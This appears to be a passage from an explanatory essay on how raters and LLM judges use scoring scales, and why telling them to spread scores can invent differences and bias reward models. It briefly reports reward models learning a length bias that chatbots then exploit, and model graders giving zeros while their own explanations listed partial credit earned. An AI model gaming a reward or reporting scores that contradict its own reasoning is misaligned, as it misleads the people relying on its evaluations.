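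Some of the bunching looks like a response set. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that tends to give a 4, and found that reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores had little effect on most judges' overall score distributions. Changing the numerical range matters more. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) converted scores from several ranges to a common scale of 0 to 100 and found that they varied substantially, with narrow and shifted ranges producing lower scores. It attributes the variation to judges favouring particular numbers. A judge that always answered 4 would award 75 out of 100 on a scale of 1 to 5 but 33 on a scale of 1 to 10, whatever the quality of the answer.

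Bunched scores cause the most trouble when a developer needs to choose between two answers. *Reference-Free Rating* reports that judges often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the answer labelled as better in the data, and only slightly less to the worse one. Both answers may deserve high scores. But on a five-point scale, the better answer scored higher in only 50.1% of pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, and in 16.9% with the smaller InternLM2.5. Many of the remaining pairs were ties.

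The same judges were also inconsistent. Across ten sampled ratings of each answer, at least one in five differed from the most common rating. If two answers are close in quality, a judge that used more of the scale could turn a tie into a wrong ranking. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, which gives finer information than the single score it prints. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) discusses averaging over those probabilities instead of taking the most likely score. Two answers that would both receive a 4 can then get 3.8 and 4.3 without any instruction to the judge to spread its scores.

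## Telling raters of AI outputs to spread their scores

A developer may find that a rater gives nearly every answer an 8 out of 10, or scores each answer almost the same on every dimension. The easiest response is to add a sentence to the rating guidelines, which might ask raters to use the whole scale or to give each answer some higher and some lower scores. Outputs usually differ in quality, so a rater can use more of the scale by exaggerating real differences. But a single output may be equally good on every dimension, and a rater told to vary its scores may have to invent a difference.

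### Stretched scores and invented differences

The numbers in this example are invented. Two answers differ in true quality by half a point, and a rater's score for each contains independent, normally distributed noise. The rater gives the better answer the higher score with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two scores before noise, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $g$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, the better answer gets the higher score about 76% of the time.

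When the developer tells the rater to spread the scores, the rater might move every score 1.58 times as far from the average, which enlarges the gap and the noise by the same factor. Or the rater might add differences unrelated to quality, which doubles the noise and leaves the gap unchanged. The table assumes that true quality has a standard deviation of .5 across all the answers.

| | Gap | Noise in each score | Standard deviation of all scores | Better answer wins |
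|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | .50 | .50 | .71 | 76% |
| Rater stretches the scores | .79 | .79 | 1.12 | 76% |
| Rater invents differences | .50 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 64% |

Both raters end up with the same spread, so a developer who checked only the spread would think the instruction had worked equally well on both.

As with workplace ratings, stretching the scores keeps the ranking but changes the absolute values. An answer half a point below the average drops to 0.79 points below it and may fall under a fixed pass mark. Stretching is also a problem when only some of the raters scoring the same answers do it, because those raters then have more influence on the averages.

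Some evidence suggests that model judges can change how they use a scale while ranking answers in nearly the same order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. A seven-level format lowered its humour ratings by 7.6 percentage points, and a three-level format raised its relevance ratings by 5.9 points. The new ratings had rank correlations of .963 to .996 with the old ones. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which has model judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems, also found that rewording the prompt changed the scale but barely changed the order, with rank correlations above .9. That check averaged 64 scores for each solution, which removes most of the noise, so a developer who collects one score per answer should expect a less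 stable order. Neither test included an instruction to spread scores.

### What the extra noise does to a reward model

Developers can turn scores into preference labels, which mark the better of two answers. In the example, the differences that raters invent raise the share of wrong labels from 24% to 36%. Averaging the scores of four raters would bring it back to 24%, because averaging four independent scores halves the noise. The instruction would then have quadrupled the cost of the labels.

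A common type of reward model learns from these labels by giving each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers equals the log odds that one answer beats the other. When the win rate falls from 76% to 64%, this difference halves, from about 1.15 to about .57. The model still scores the better answer higher if it has enough data, but with little data it puts more pairs in the wrong order.

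Random noise is the milder problem, since more data can average it out. Raters who have to score two similar answers differently may all rely on the same feature, such as length. More data then only strengthens the reward model's bias toward longer answers, and a chatbot trained on its scores learns to write them.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern consistent with this when people and twelve model judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one for overall quality 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The difference disappeared when the lengths were within 25% of each other. Longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the cause. On 8.9% of the judgments, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that people had rejected. In more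 than half of these cases, the judges picked a winner where people saw a tie.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) describes reward models that learn both the mean and the variance of raters' scores for each answer. If raters invented differences to spread their scores, they would inflate the variance, and an answer that everyone thought was fine would look controversial.

### Asking for different scores within one answer

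A rater who is asked to use the whole scale can comply by stretching the differences between scores. This can't spread the scores within an answer that deserves the same score on every dimension, because there are no differences to stretch.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, and a rater gives the answer a 1 for both correctness and helpfulness. If the guidelines require these scores to differ, the rater has to raise one of them. The reward model then learns either that the deadline was partly right or that a wrong deadline is somewhat helpful. Similarly, the rater has to lower one of the scores for a flawless answer.

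Researchers sometimes treat separating the scores for different dimensions as a goal in itself. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model scores each quality of a text in a fresh context, partly to "maximize the distinctiveness of each creativity dimension". The fresh contexts are reasonable because they stop the model from copying its earlier scores. But if original texts also tend to be fluent, making the two scores as distinct as possible would make them less accurate.

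Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators marked a tie on safety in 94.6% of pairs of answers, on truthfulness in 72.4%, on relevance in 42.7% and on naturalness in 38.4%. They preferred one answer on one of these criteria and the other answer on another in only 10.2% of pairs. A guideline telling raters to expect such trade-offs would usually be wrong, at least for answers like these. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so some ties may come from annotators not looking hard enough.

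### What happens when a prompt tells a judge how to mark

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they told human annotators of AI outputs to spread their scores and then compared those scores with a criterion. The closest test on model judges concerns strictness. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade the code that 570 students wrote in a computer vision exam. Two people also graded every student, and the average of their scores was the criterion. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

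Each model graded the exam with a neutral prompt and again with a short preamble describing a harsh teaching assistant. The preamble told the model to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." That sentence rules out the middle of the scale for faulty code, so it spreads scores out as well as lowering them.

With the preamble, the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models rose above 8 points, and three of the 14 gave almost everyone zero. Commercial models also became less accurate, but to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. The harsh tone mattered less than the ban on partial credit. When Habibullah and colleagues tested the sentences separately on three models, the description of a harsh assistant changed the error by less than two points,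 while the ban made two of the three stop grading.

They read the written explanations from two runs in which models had given many zeros. The explanations listed partial credit that the student had earned for 20% of the zeros in one run and 43% in the other. Some of Pulakos's students similarly described judging a manager one way and writing down something else to satisfy the course, though the models' reasons may be quite different.

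On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble worsened the grading of ten open models and improved that of seven. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had been too generous, so advice to mark lower often moved them in the right direction. On the first exam, no model had been more than 1.68 points too generous, and none improved. This fits the argument about leniency in workplace ratings, that a warning against high marks helps only raters who mark too high. A developer would need to know whether a model is too generous before writing the warning, and a developer with human grades could simply correct the scores.

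Instructions don't always have the intended effect. In *Presentation Sensitivity*, one model's relevance ratings fell by 2.1 percentage points even though the prompt included an instruction to give the highest rating. Another model's ratings rose by 2.7 points and came closer to the human average.

### How far the workplace studies carry over

The evidence against telling human annotators to spread their scores comes from the workplace studies. Stamoulis's experiment is the most relevant because the trainer asked students to give each person some high and some low scores. Those students were then worse than the control group at judging who was strong on what.

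Telling annotators to spread their scores would probably lower their accuracy too, mainly because the instruction contains no information about the answer they are rating, just as it contains none about a taped interview. The harm should be smaller, though, partly because annotators can reread an answer and check its facts, whereas Stamoulis's students had to judge a performance that was over. Annotators who look for a weakness are therefore more likely to find a real one. Some dimensions used for AI outputs are also nearly unrelated, such as verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so most answers probably do deserve different scores on those two. The instruction would do more harm to ratings of correctness and helpfulness, which naturally go together.

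Quality control might make the harm worse. If the guidelines had taught most annotators to spread their scores, a developer who removed those who disagreed with the rest, as Nvidia did, might lose the few who ignored the guidelines and gave equal scores to an answer whose quality was the same on every attribute.

Trained supervisors may follow a rule only partly and forget it after a month, but a model judge gets the prompt again for every answer. A bad sentence in the prompt can therefore affect every score, though a developer can delete it at once.

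### When more spread is useful

The best case for spreading is that ties throw information away, as they did for the judges in *Reference-Free Rating*.

To see how much a finer scale could recover, suppose the two answers from the first example deserve 4.0 and 4.5. The noise is still .5, but the rater must now give a whole number no higher than 5. Switching to a scale with a maximum of 10 doubles both the gap and the noise, so the answers deserve 8 and 9.

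| Scale | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score 5 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Top score 10 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The finer scale nearly halves the ties. If a coin toss settled the remaining ties, the better answer would win 74% of the time instead of 70%. This modest gain depends on the rater being able to use the extra steps. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that model judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10.

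How widely a judge should spread its scores also depends on how good the judge is. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that judges' average score at each worker rating covered a narrower range than the workers' scale. By Cronbach's formula, an imperfect judge should spread its scores less than the true ones, so the narrower range may not be a central-tendency error. At the best spread, a judge whose scores correlate .7 with the workers' ratings would raise its average score by only about half a point for each point on the workers' scale. One Llama judge gave nearly the same score to everything, and it clearly should have spread its scores more or been replaced.

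A developer can also get finer scores from a language model without asking for them, by averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each one, as *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* reports that these probabilities spread out more, and performance often improves, when the judge scores without first writing out its reasoning. The extra spread comes from the judge's uncertainty about the answer, so it carries information that spread produced by instructions may not.

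### Examples for each score

Raters who bunch their scores may not know what a 2 or a 5 looks like. Examples of each score show them, and work for the same reason that training on the standards improved accuracy in the workplace experiments.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested GPT-5 on 597 drawings of clock faces, which clinicians score from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. With only a written description of each score, GPT-5 was off by .67 of a point on average and gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that deserved one. After it saw 30 scored drawings, five for each score, its average error fell to .56 and it gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one. The examples helped less with drawings that deserved a 0, where the share it scored correctly rose from 35% to 41%.

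Scored examples can also make a rater's scores bunch more when bunching is accurate. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, people gave most news summaries the top score for fluency, but Gemini-Flash gave it to only 1%. After seeing four scored examples, Gemini-Flash gave the top score to 68%. Asking it to use the whole scale would have given it no reason to move most of its scores to one end.

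Written descriptions are less reliable than examples. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword prompts generally beat long guidelines when models scored essays trait by trait, though longer descriptions often helped with a single overall score. It also matters what the description refers to. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* tested a prompt that reserves the maximum for a fully correct answer and the minimum for a completely incorrect one, which invites the judge to use the whole scale only when the answers call for it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends showing the judge an answer that deserves full marks, which improved scoring in its tests.

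### A separate pass for each attribute

Scoring each attribute in a separate call lowers halo. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score the five competencies of Brazilian essays separately, the median halo fell from .31 to .16. The effect on accuracy is much less impressive:

| Test | Effect of separate passes on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues, twelve judges, five criteria | Down .2 points on average, or 3.0 when judges also had to explain their verdicts |
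| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three judges on nine datasets | Little or no difference in 16 of 27 comparisons, two clear gains, two clear losses, seven unclear |

The only two losses in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were on essays by language learners, where scoring in separate passes lowered two judges' accuracy by about six points. One of the gains was 4.5 points on HelpSteer2. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also found slightly better agreement with people when models scored nine writing criteria separately.

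As in the rater training experiments, halo fell sharply and accuracy changed little. Scoring each attribute in a separate pass is still much safer than telling the judge to vary its scores, because a judge that sees one attribute at a time can give straight 4s to an answer that is equally good on every attribute. For the three judges in *Decision Models*, separate passes cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as scoring everything together, although they took almost five times as many requests.

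### Direct comparison

Raters who pick the better of two answers don't use a scale, so leniency and bunching can't affect the result. But not allowing ties also tells raters to find a difference. If annotators had had to pick a winner on truthfulness for every pair in Mikhailov and colleagues' data, nearly three-quarters of the labels would have recorded a difference that the annotators didn't see.

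Judges in that study could declare a tie but did so far less often than people. Their choices also depended on the order of the answers, and when they judged a pair in both orders, they picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%. Running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the preferred answer changes would remove much of this effect. It wouldn't let a comparison show that both answers are bad, a limitation that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

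### Correcting the scores afterwards

Rudner (1992) notes in *Reducing Errors Due to the Use of Judges* that leniency distorts a ranking when different raters score different candidates, because some candidates get more lenient raters than others. Large annotation projects normally have different raters score different items.

The many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias* recommends, estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of each system:

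$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_p - \alpha_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of system $n$, $\delta_p$ is the difficulty of prompt $p$, $\alpha_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$ rather than the score below it. Raters need to score some of the same items, because otherwise the model can't separate a rater's leniency from the quality of the answers they happened to get.

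This form of the model has one severity figure per rater and no term for how widely a rater spreads scores, so it would fit badly if annotators followed a spreading instruction to different degrees. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, rather than as something to adjust away. That is good advice here, because no correction can separate real differences from ones a rater invented.

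Human scores for a small sample allow a more direct correction. Sunkavalli's judges had a typical error of 191 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Subtracting each judge's average error on 10 human-scored essays cut this to 167, and using 100 essays cut it to 160. A straight-line adjustment, which changes the spread of the scores as well as their level, cut it to 154, but the difference was too small to be sure of. These corrections therefore removed part of the error in the level of the scores but did little about disagreements over particular essays. For one severe judge and a pass mark of 600, correction lowered the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

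### Checking against known scores

All of these methods require some items with trusted scores, if only to check whether they helped. A small sample can be enough to tell whether a judge has become harsher. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes in severity between model versions, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

Accuracy on such items should also be compared with a baseline. On HelpSteer2, *Decision Models* compared three language models with a rule that gave every answer the same scores. The rule matched the human score 60.0% of the time, while the models matched it 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. The human scores were so bunched that the models lost accuracy by moving away from the common values. The rule cannot choose between two answers, so a developer who needs a ranking should also check how often the judge correctly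 orders pairs whose ranking is known.

A judge can also learn from known scores. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 pieces of work marked by humans. The models became at least as accurate as a human grader on both exams. The harsh preambles then changed their error by at most .32 points, because the models had already learned from the marked work what the marks meant.
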